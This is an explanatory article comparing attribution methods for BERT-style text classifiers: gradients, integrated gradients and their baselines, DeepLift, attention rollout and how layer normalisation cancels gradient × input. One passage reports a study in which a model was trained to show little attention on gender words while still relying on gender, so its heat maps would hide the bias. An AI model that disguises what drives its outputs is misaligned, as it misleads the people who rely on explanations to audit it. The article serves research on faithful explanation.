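# Comparing attribution methods for transformer text classifiers: reliability, robustness and ablation tests

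## What is being explained when a classifier's words are scored?

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. In a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, the parts are words or pieces of words. Readers usually see the scores as a heat map. In a film review that the model labels positive, for example, *superbly* might appear in dark green and *dull* in red. Developers use these maps to look for errors and biases, and people who act on a model's decisions use them to judge whether to trust a particular decision. Researchers disagree about how far the maps support either use, since different methods often colour the same sentence differently.

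Much of this research concerns classifiers in the style of BERT, a Google language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder, which takes in a whole text at once and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers), whereas the model behind a chatbot writes text one token at a time. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, who build encoders commercially, write in *ModernELECTRA* (2026) that encoders are still "the workhorse of production NLP". *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) found that fine-tuned BERT-family models were competitive with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. A newer use of encoders is checking the output of larger models. After a trial on 563,216 question-answer pairs, *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) recommends them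 as a cheap first filter for harmful answers.

### From a review to a label

Take the review *A dull plot, but superbly acted.* A tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Suppose that this vocabulary contains *superb* but not *superbly*. The tokenizer then produces *superb* and *##ly*, where the hash signs mark a piece that continues the one before. It also puts a special token, [CLS] (for "classification"), at the front and another, [SEP] (for "separator"), at the end. The result is eleven tokens:

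[CLS] · a · dull · plot · , · but · superb · ##ly · acted · . · [SEP]

Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers, the size used in BERT's base version. This vector is the sum of three embeddings learned in training: a word embedding for the token, a position embedding for its place in the sequence, and a segment embedding that marks whether it belongs to the first or second text of a pair. A single review has only one segment, so the segment embedding is the same for every token. The input to the rest of the network is therefore a table of 11 × 768 = 8,448 numbers. Gradient-based methods start from this table because a token's vocabulary index can't vary continuously.

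The table passes through twelve layers. In each layer, twelve attention heads assign every token a set of weights over all the tokens in the review, and use these weights to mix information from the other tokens into that token's vector. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so the vector for *superb* can include information from *but* on its left and *acted* on its right. By the last layer, the vector for *dull* may contain information from the entire review, so attribution methods trace the output back to the input tokens rather than just inspecting the final vectors.

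The classification decision uses only the final vector at [CLS]. In common implementations, this vector first passes through one more layer with a tanh function, which maps each number to between −1 and 1. AllenNLP's documentation for *bert_pooler* describes this layer as part of BERT itself. A final weight matrix then turns the vector into one raw score, or logit, per class. For two classes, this matrix has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. These are the only new parameters in a model of 110 million, but fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) adjusts all the others too.

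The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. With z₊ for the positive logit and z₋ for the negative one, the probability of the positive class is

p₊ = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)).

If the review receives z₊ = 1.5 and z₋ = −1.0, then p₊ is about 0.92, and the classifier outputs "positive".

### What an attribution is, and what it leaves open

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a vector φ(f, x) that distributes credit or blame for the output f(x) among the features of the input x. For classifiers with several classes, f is the logit of one chosen class. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the class an explicit input, so a method takes a model, a class and a text and returns one score per token. The example review therefore has eleven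 scores for "positive" and eleven more for "negative", and a second classifier would give different scores. A score describes a token's contribution to one model's output for one class in one text, not the word's importance in general.

Anyone who computes such scores must first pick a class, usually the one the model predicted. If the prediction is wrong, scores for that class point to what misled the model, while scores for the correct class show what evidence it found for the right answer. Atanasova and colleagues computed scores for every class, and used those for the correct class when they compared the results with words that people had marked. The choice matters even with two classes, because the decision depends only on the difference between their logits, z₊ − z₋. If *acted* raises both logits by 0.8, an attribution for the positive logit credits the word with 0.8, although the word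 does not change the probabilities. Explaining the difference between the logits avoids this, but with three or more classes someone must choose which other class's logit to subtract.

Explaining the probability instead of the logit also changes the scores, because softmax flattens out near 0 and 1. If deleting a word lowers the gap between the two logits from 2 to 0, the probability drops from 0.88 to 0.50. The same reduction from 7 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.999 to 0.993, so the word looks almost irrelevant. Gradients shrink too, because with two classes the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p₊(1 − p₊). The ranking of tokens within one review stays the same, but scores from a confident prediction and an unsure one are no longer on the same scale. Logits avoid this flattening, but users see probabilities, and tests that delete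 highlighted words commonly measure them. A method may therefore compute its scores from one quantity and be tested on the other.

Scores can also be signed or unsigned. Signed scores distinguish *superb*, which supports the positive class, from *dull*, which counts against it. Unsigned scores show only that both words mattered. Both conventions are valid, but mixing them causes problems, for instance when scores are compared with human highlights. Someone asked to highlight the reasons for a positive label would choose *superbly acted* and not *dull*, so an unsigned method that ranks *dull* first would be penalized for reporting a real influence.

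When a tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, their scores must be combined to give a score for the word. Suppose *superbly* is split into *superb*, which scores 0.6, and *##ly*, which scores 0.1, while *acted* is a single token that scores 0.4. *Superbly* ranks above *acted* if its token scores are added (0.7) or the larger is taken (0.6), but below it if they are averaged (0.35). Adding preserves the total, which matters for methods whose scores are supposed to add up to the output or to a change in it. With unsigned scores, however, adding favours rare words, because the tokenizer splits them into more tokens. Methods that delete words can remove both tokens together, though the effect may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

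Special tokens cause a similar problem. [CLS] and [SEP] have embeddings like any other token, so most methods assign them scores, sometimes large ones. These scores are of little use to a reader, because the input vector at [CLS] is the same for every review and its score cannot identify anything the reviewer wrote. But if a method's scores add up to a fixed total, leaving the special tokens out of the heat map hides part of that total. Deletion methods normally keep both tokens, because the classifier computes its prediction from [CLS].

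Users rarely see such choices, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution.

### Convincing and correct are different things

Suppose that nearly every training review with a comma was positive, and that the classifier learned to rely on the comma alone. A heat map that highlights *superbly acted* would persuade almost anyone but misrepresent the model. An accurate map would highlight the comma, even though that would look like a software bug. A user who believed the first map would wrongly expect the classifier to label *Superbly acted* as positive without a comma.

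In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They illustrated the danger of confusing the two with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

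*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes a study in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on *he* and *she* while still relying on gender for its predictions. Anyone who took the attention weights as the explanation would have concluded that the model had no gender bias. Odd-looking highlights are also hard to interpret, because the heat map alone can't show whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. If a sentiment classifier's heat map highlights *the* and *a*, Lyu and colleagues point out, the model may really depend on those words because of some quirk in its training data, or the model may be fine and the method wrong.

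Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Every highlight would be false as an explanation of the classifier's decision, but users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words. Their decisions would improve because the look of the map correlates with whether the classifier is correct.

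Plausibility still has value. As Lyu and colleagues note about model weights in general, a printout of all 110 million parameters would be perfectly faithful but useless. Atanasova and colleagues included agreement with human highlights among their measures because they assumed users find such explanations easier to follow. They did not treat it as evidence of faithfulness, and in their results high scores on one did not reliably go with high scores on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg were later more critical of plausibility in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), which treats its pursuit in AI explanations as an ethical issue because persuasion serves the explainer and not necessarily the recipient.

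### Why there is no answer key

A classifier's labels are easy to grade because people have labelled the test texts, but attributions have no equivalent ground truth. People can mark the words that would have persuaded them, but the model may have relied on different words. Experts also cannot grade a heat map by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if experts understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation.

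Even though every multiplication inside BERT can be inspected, the question of how much one word contributed can have several answers. Imagine a classifier that gives the text *not bad* a positive score of 1, and gives *not* alone, *bad* alone and an empty text a score of 0. Removing either word from the full text lowers the score by 1, so each word gets an attribution of 1. Adding either word to the empty text leaves the score at 0, so each gets 0. Averaging over the two orders in which the words could be added gives each ½. All three calculations are correct for the same model. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is right is usually an ill-posed question, because it amounts to asking which mathematical assumptions one prefers. This explains why no single list of true scores exists. But it goes a little too far for practical purposes, since a method that highlights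 a word with no effect on the model's output is plainly wrong under any sensible assumptions.

Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, by checking for something that faithful scores ought to bring with them. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions beneath these tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method should explain both alike.
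- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so a small change that leaves the decision alone should leave the explanation alone too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently, so deleting the highest-scored words should change the output.

Each of these assumptions can be challenged. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption that models with identical predictions reason identically, noting that different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by entirely different steps. The phrase *not bad* is a counterexample to the assumption that words contribute independently to a prediction. A failed test can therefore mean either that the explanation is unfaithful or that the assumption does not hold for that model. A passed test is also weak evidence, because the tested properties are at most necessary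 for faithfulness and never sufficient. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method could be strictly faithful on every input, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Since the correct explanation is usually unknown, the main workaround is to create a case where it is known by training a classifier to depend on a word that the researchers planted.

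### The usual datasets

Five collections of English text recur in these experiments:

- **SST-2**: sentences and phrases from film reviews, positive or negative, with about 67,000 training examples.
- **IMDB**: whole film reviews, positive or negative, 25,000 of them for training.
- **Yelp**: customer reviews of restaurants and other businesses, often reduced from star ratings to positive and negative.
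- **AG-News**: news items in four topic classes, with 120,000 for training.
- **e-SNLI**: about 549,000 training pairs of sentences, in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

Of the five datasets, only e-SNLI has human highlights. In one example, a person "holds a stick" in the first sentence and walks away "empty-handed" in the second, and annotators marked those words as the reason for the label "contradiction". Atanasova and colleagues use the abbreviation IMDB in their results for Movie Reviews, a different and much smaller dataset with 1,399 training texts. Its reviews average 835 tokens in the test set, but the default BERT configuration in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* accepts at most 512.

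## How do gradients become word scores?

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as an input changes. Training a neural network requires gradients, so every deep-learning library can compute them. Many attribution methods reuse this calculation to score words. Turning a gradient into a word score requires several choices, which software often makes by default.

### Why gradients start at the embeddings

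*Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a worked guide from the software company Seldon, computes its scores at the output of the embedding layer because embeddings can vary continuously and vocabulary indices can't. If *dull* is entry 5,000 in the vocabulary, no word is entry 5,000.5, and entry 5,001 may be an unrelated word.

Write xᵢ for the embedding of token i and f for the logit of the chosen class. The plain gradient is

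gᵢ = ∂f / ∂xᵢ,

a vector of 768 slopes. A single backward pass through the network produces these vectors for all tokens at once. If the embedding of token i moves by a small vector d, the logit changes by about gᵢ · d. This dot product multiplies matching components and adds up the results. The approximation holds only for small moves, whereas deleting *dull* or replacing it with *superb* is a large one.

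The gradient is the same for a token's word, position and segment embeddings, because BERT adds them together. But a method that multiplies the gradient by the input gives different scores depending on whether "the input" means the word embedding alone or the sum.

### From a vector to a single score

A heat map needs one number per token. Imagine that embeddings had three components instead of 768, and that the positive logit had these gradients:

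| | *dull* | *superb* | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 3, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | |
| Gradient | (4, −1, 0) | (2, 2, 2) | |
| Mean of the gradient | 1 | 2 | *superb* |
| L1 norm of the gradient (sum of absolute values) | 5 | 6 | *superb* |
| L2 norm of the gradient (root of the sum of squares) | 4.12 | 3.46 | *dull* |
| Dot product of gradient and embedding | −1 | 3 | *superb* |
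| L2 norm of their elementwise product | 3.61 | 1.73 | *dull* |

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found that different earlier studies had used the mean, the L1 norm or the L2 norm to reduce a word's gradient to one score. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the logit could change as the embedding moves. The L1 norm is the equivalent rate when the limit is on how far each component can move rather than on the total distance. Both norms are unsigned. The mean corresponds to raising all 768 components together, a direction with no particular meaning in language, and it lets positive and negative slopes cancel. When Bastings and colleagues planted words in BERT's training data that determined the label, the mean did far worse than either norm at finding them.

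The dot product gᵢ · xᵢ is usually called gradient × input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the multiplication with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, however much the person invests. If the person puts 100,000 into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, multiplying each gradient by its input gives 105,000 and 10,000, the amounts the two investments contribute to the predicted capital. Ancona and colleagues call the gradients local attributions and the products global attributions.

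"Contributes" here means compared with investing nothing. Gradient × input also implicitly uses zero as its reference, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It is a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input went from zero to its actual value. Investing zero money is easy to interpret, but an embedding of zeros is harder to interpret because no token has one.

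The name "gradient × input" is also ambiguous. Bastings and colleagues use it for the dot product, while Atanasova and colleagues multiply the two vectors component by component and then take either the mean or the L2 norm. The mean is the dot product divided by 768, so it ranks tokens identically. The L2 norm discards the sign and can reverse the ranking. In the table, *dull* counts against the positive class by the dot product but ranks highest by the norm. Results for "gradient × input" are hard to compare across papers when a paper doesn't say which version it used.

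### When the gradient is zero

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate a weakness of all these scores with a function of one variable,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others alone. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so gradient × input is 0 too, even though raising x from 0 to 2 is the only reason the output went from 0 to 1. This is called saturation.

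Something similar can happen in a review that contains both *superb* and *wonderful*, if either word alone would push the output to its maximum. Small changes to either embedding then have no effect. BERT mostly uses smooth functions instead of ReLU, so its gradients tend to become very small without reaching zero. In the tanh layer above [CLS], for instance, the slope at an input of 3 is about 0.01.

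SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added to the embeddings. *GrAInS* (2025) gives it as

(1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ) / ∂xᵢ,

where each εₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Averaging evens out gradients that jump around between neighbouring points, but it overcomes saturation only if the noise reaches the sloping part of the function. With σ = 0.5 in the example above, about 2% of the noisy copies fall below 1, so the average gradient is about 0.02.

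Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, instead follows the function all the way from a baseline input x′, which stands for "no information". It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the result by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the points on the line are 2α. The slope is 1 until α = ½ and 0 after that, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance from the baseline, 2, gives an attribution of 1.

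That this equals the change in the output is no coincidence. Let h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the IG scores. Therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

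This property is called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign" of the scores. If a review has a positive logit of 1.5 and the baseline has one of 0.3, the scores add up to 1.2, and a word with a score of 0.6 accounts for half of the difference. Completeness holds only if the 768 components for each token are added together, as they are in the dot product, so taking a norm instead breaks it.

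Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it among the words. Giving every token an equal share would satisfy it, and so would integrating along any other path from x′ to x, since the derivation doesn't require a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by proving that no other single path always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles, but they concede that some choices are a matter of taste. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG gives the whole output of 1 to x₁. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each of them ½.

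### DeepLift: one large step instead of many small ones

IG needs a gradient at every point it samples, whereas DeepLift, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the text with a reference input in one step. It runs the network once on each and records the activation of every unit in each run. Then it works backwards from the output as in computing a gradient, but at each nonlinear function it replaces the slope with the ratio Δy/Δx, the change in the function's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. In the saturation example this ratio is (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 again gives 1.

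Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLift usually approximates IG well, especially in simple models. But the chain rule does not generally hold for the ratios DeepLift uses. Sundararajan and colleagues show that, as a result, two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different DeepLift scores. The scores may also not add up to the output difference when a network multiplies two changing quantities. Ancona and colleagues saw DeepLift fail in recurrent networks for this reason. This also matters for BERT, because attention multiplies weights by vectors and both depend on the text.

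*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives rules for such products. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 2. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.2, a change of 1. Using the slopes at the final point would credit the two changes with 0.8 and 0.6, a total of 1.4. Liang and colleagues instead multiply each change by the other factor's average over the two runs. The change in the weight gets 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the change in the value gets 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, for the correct total of 1. With similar rules for the other operations, the token scores sum to the measured change in the output. On Qwen3-8B, a language model that generates text, their method did better than six others on ten of thirteen tasks in a deletion test. They did not test it on classifiers.

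### Choosing a baseline for text

IG explains how the model's output for an input differs from its output for a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what IG explains. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal of its own and gives an output close to zero. They use a black image for vision models and the zero vector for text. They argue that training leaves unimportant words with short embeddings, and that the zero vector is the limiting case, though they acknowledge that it does not correspond to a valid input. The choice of which embeddings to set to zero also matters, because zeroing the word embeddings leaves the position embeddings in place, while zeroing the sum of the two also removes word order.

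Another option is [PAD], the filler token that makes the texts in a batch equally long. Seldon's guide replaces every ordinary token with [PAD] but keeps [CLS] and [SEP]. Because these two special tokens are the same in the text and the baseline, they score exactly 0, so a heat map can leave them out without hiding part of the total.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that [PAD] has an untrained embedding, which could by chance be close to that of a meaningful word. Enguehard prefers [MASK] because BERT learned in pre-training to treat it as a placeholder for any word. But BERT's pre-training selected only 15% of the tokens in a text for prediction, so a text made entirely of [MASK] tokens is unfamiliar too, and Bastings and colleagues note that fine-tuning does not use [MASK] at all. The argument is stronger for diffusion language models, which generate text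 by filling in masked tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses [MASK] as the baseline for such a model because its training includes masks at every position. It adds that models that write one token at a time have no trained equivalent.

Experiments have not settled which baseline is best. In Enguehard's tests on three sentiment datasets, IG performed much better with [MASK] than with [PAD]. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four baselines: zero, [PAD], [MASK] and the average of all embeddings. Their model was a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that rates how goal-directed a text is. When they removed the highest-scored words and measured the change in the output, [MASK] gave the worst results on all four of their datasets. The differences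 were small, and they chose the zero vector.

### How many steps are enough?

In practice, software replaces IG's integral with an average over m points on the line:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

In the saturation example, five steps give 0.8 instead of 1, and 101 steps give 0.99. For a real classifier the exact scores are unknown, but completeness gives their total, so users can check whether the computed scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference, and advise using more steps if the two do not match. A highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

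More steps make the sum more accurate but do not necessarily rank the words better. Enguehard tested this for BERT on SST-2 using comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scored tokens are removed. Going from 50 to 250 steps reduced the error in the sum from 0.304 to 0.055 but raised comprehensiveness only from 0.345 to 0.352. Aghababaei and colleagues saw almost no change in their removal tests beyond 50 steps, although the error in the sum kept falling until about 300. Of their four baselines, [MASK] had the smallest error in the sum but did worst in the removal tests, so a small error shows that the integration is accurate without showing that the baseline is suitable.

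### Paths between words

Halfway between *superb* and [MASK] lies a vector that belongs to no token. IG nevertheless asks for the classifier's gradient there, and at many similar points, although the classifier has only ever processed the embeddings of real tokens. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points may not reflect how the model treats actual text. Their alternative, Discretized IG, bends the path so that it passes close to real words:

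1. Start at the word's embedding and find its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one neighbour as the anchor. One version picks the neighbour that will need the smallest adjustment in the next step, and another picks the one with the most components already between the word and the baseline.
3. Move any component of the anchor that is not between the word and the baseline, so that it is. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path.
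4. Repeat from the anchor until there are enough points, then finish at the baseline.

Suppose the word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0), and the path has four steps. If the anchor is at (3, 5), its first component stays the same because it lies between 4 and 0. Its second component does not lie between 2 and 0, so the method replaces it with 2 − 2/4 = 1.5, and the path goes through (3, 1.5). This adjustment keeps every component moving in one direction, which Sanyal and Ren require for approximating the integral by a sum.

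With [PAD] as the baseline, Discretized IG outperformed IG in eight of nine combinations of three BERT-style models and three sentiment datasets. For BERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.237 to 0.292. People who compared highlights for 50 sentences from each of two datasets also ranked its explanations higher. But it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from keeping the path close to words. The distance from the path to the nearest words correlated only weakly (0.32) with the test results. On IMDB, a version that picked its anchors at random from the whole vocabulary achieved about 90% of the improvement over IG on one measure.

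Discretized IG also makes the sum harder to improve. Adding steps to IG samples the same line more finely, but adding steps to Discretized IG produces a longer path through more words, and the error grows. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between the existing points. Three rounds of this cut the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, with slightly worse results in the word-removal test. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another way to choose points near real words, and reports better results than existing methods on almost all its measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

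Enguehard instead objects that IG and Discretized IG change all the words at once, so the text halfway along the path may have a different meaning. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with [MASK] as the baseline, plain IG had higher comprehensiveness than Discretized IG in all nine combinations. This suggests that Discretized IG's earlier advantage depended heavily on using [PAD] as the baseline.

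Enguehard's own method, Sequential IG, computes each word's score separately, using a baseline in which only that word is replaced by [MASK] and a path from that baseline to the full text. Completeness then holds for each word separately, so before rescaling, the score of word i is f(x) − f(x with word i masked). In the earlier example, where only the full phrase *not bad* scores 1, each word would get 1, for a total of 2. Sequential IG had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations.

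That formula also defines occlusion, which masks one token at a time and measures the change in the output. With enough steps, Sequential IG must therefore produce the same ranking as occlusion with [MASK], which needs no gradients and only one extra run of the model per word. Enguehard did not include occlusion in the comparison, so it is unclear whether Sequential IG has any advantage over it.

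Sequential IG is slow because it repeats the whole integration for every word. Explaining 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT took Enguehard about five days on one graphics processor. With only 10 steps per word, Sequential IG took about as long on SST-2 as IG with 250 steps, and its comprehensiveness was still higher (0.373 against 0.352). Aghababaei and colleagues found less benefit. In their tests, Sequential IG took about ten times as long as IG (4.7 seconds per text instead of 0.45) and improved comprehensiveness only for texts of up to about ten tokens.

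Several papers from 2026 change the path or the baseline in other ways. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the IG scores from many baselines along the line between x′ and x. This gives more weight to gradients near the real text, but the scores no longer add up to f(x) − f(x′). The shortfall is the average output over the sampled baselines minus the output at x′. In the saturation example, baselines spread evenly between 0 and 2 give a score of only 0.25, because most of them are on or close to the flat part.

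*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) breaks the difference between text and baseline into components and introduces the largest ones first. The method was designed for images. On text, when it followed that order strictly, it did worse than plain IG in three of four settings. Its results approached IG's only as its path became nearly straight. In the fourth setting, BERT-large on IMDB, gradient × input beat every path method tested.

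Evidence from larger models is also mixed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared a gradient-based score with a version integrated from a zero baseline and concluded that the unfamiliar part of the path distorts the scores for large language models. *GrAInS*, however, found IG more reliable than the plain gradient or SmoothGrad for identifying influential tokens in such models.

IG can also start from vectors deeper in the network. *LIG* (2026) applies it within individual transformer layers, and one of its baselines replaces every other token's vector with the vector of the token whose output is being explained. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) extends IG to any layer and any step of a diffusion model's text generation. But for a classifier, scores from a deeper layer are harder to read as word scores,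 because each token's vector there also contains information from the surrounding words.

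## How are attributions adapted to attention and layer normalisation?

Attention weights are convenient to use as word scores because the model already computes them and, in each head, the weights from [CLS] to the tokens of the text are positive and add up to 1. Jain and Wallace argued against this use in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) because they found that the weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based scores and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the verdict depends on what one means by an explanation, and that swapping in new weights after training does not test the model as trained. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) make the more basic objection in *AttnLRP* that attention weights are not specific to a class and leave out the rest of the network. In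 *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) ranked the tokens of each text once for the predicted class and once for another class. BERT's attention weights gave identical rankings, so a heat map would show the same words as evidence for "positive" and for "negative".

### Rollout and gradient-scaled attention

Because token vectors mix from layer to layer, a large last-layer attention weight on *dull* may have little to do with that word. Attention rollout, a method that Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, traces this mixing back to the input. It averages the heads of layer ℓ into one matrix Aℓ and adds the identity matrix I for the skip connection, which carries each token's own vector past the attention step. Then it multiplies the layers together:

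Ãℓ = ½(Aℓ + I), rollout = Ã_L · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁.

The row for [CLS] contains the token scores. Suppose a two-layer model reads only [CLS], *dull* and *superb*, with these values of Ã:

| | [CLS] | *dull* | *superb* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, row for [CLS] | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, row for [CLS] | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, row for *dull* | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1, row for *superb* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
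| Rollout for [CLS] | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

In layer 2, [CLS] puts three times as much weight on *dull* as on *superb*. But 40% of the vector for *dull* came from *superb* in layer 1, so *superb* gets the higher score (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.34).

Rollout treats an attention weight as an amount of information, regardless of what the weighted vectors contain, and it still gives the same scores for every class. When Han and colleagues removed the highest-scored tokens from texts, rollout did worse than BERT's plain last-layer attention on three of four datasets.

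Multiplying each weight by its gradient makes attention specific to a class:

sᵢ = αᵢ · ∂f/∂αᵢ,

where αᵢ is the attention weight on token i and f is the logit of the chosen class. This is gradient × input with attention weights in place of embeddings. Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined the idea with rollout in two papers from 2021. The later one, on models that process images and text together, averages the products over heads after setting negative ones to zero:

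Bℓ = mean over heads of max(0, Aℓ ⊙ ∂f/∂Aℓ), scores = (I + B_L) · … · (I + B₁),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If one head has a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2, and another has a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of −1, the products are 1 and −0.4, and the average after clipping is 0.5. As Achtibat and colleagues point out, clipping discards counter-evidence, so *dull* can never appear as a word that counts against "positive".

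Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, tested this method by starting with a text made up only of unknown-word tokens and restoring the original words from the highest score down. A good ranking makes the probability of the correct class rise early. On SST-2, random scores reached 0.664, rollout 0.713 and the clipped method 0.821, but gradient × input reached 0.847.

The unclipped product did far worse in Han and colleagues' tests. Its AOPC on SST-2 was only 0.109, against 0.386 for plain attention. AOPC measures how far the predicted class's probability falls as the highest-scored tokens are removed. Removing the lowest-scored tokens first gave 0.681, more than any method achieved with its highest-scored tokens, so the product apparently ranked the important words last. A reversed sign would produce this pattern, and could occur if the code used the gradient of the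 training loss instead of the gradient of the logit. The low score is therefore weak evidence against the method.

### Why layer normalisation cancels gradient × input

BERT normalises each token's vector right after adding up its word, position and segment embeddings, and again after every attention and feed-forward step. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

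LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + β.

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is negligible, doubling x doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the output stays the same.

Now take any function g with g(cx) = g(x) for every c > 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to c gives x · ∇g(cx) = 0, and setting c = 1 gives

x · ∇g(x) = 0.

With the other tokens held fixed, multiplying a token's summed embedding by a positive constant does not change the class logit, because the rest of the network receives only the normalised embedding. The logit's gradient with respect to the summed embedding is therefore orthogonal to that embedding. As a result, gradient × input, computed as the dot product of the two, is zero for every token, however much the token affects the prediction.

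The function g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²) shows how this happens. At (3, 4) its value is 0.6 and its gradient is (0.128, −0.096). The dot product of the gradient and the input is 3 × 0.128 − 4 × 0.096 = 0. The gradient is perpendicular to the input but nonzero, so scores that use its L1 or L2 norm are also nonzero.

Ali and colleagues prove that gradient × input keeps only a fraction ε / (var(x) + ε) of its total when it passes back through a normalisation, where ε is the small constant added to the variance. BERT's default ε is 10⁻¹², so a token ranking based on what remains would mostly reflect rounding errors.

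The result depends on where the software takes the dot product:

- **At the word embedding alone.** The scores of the word, position and segment embeddings must add up to zero. If the word scores 0.3, the other two together score −0.3. The word's score is usually not zero, but it can't be read as a share of the logit.
- **After the first normalisation.** Individual scores no longer have to vanish. But the next attention step ends in another normalisation, which cancels the total in the same way. With fixed attention weights and no bias terms, the scores of all tokens would add up to zero, so some words could score above zero only if others scored below it.

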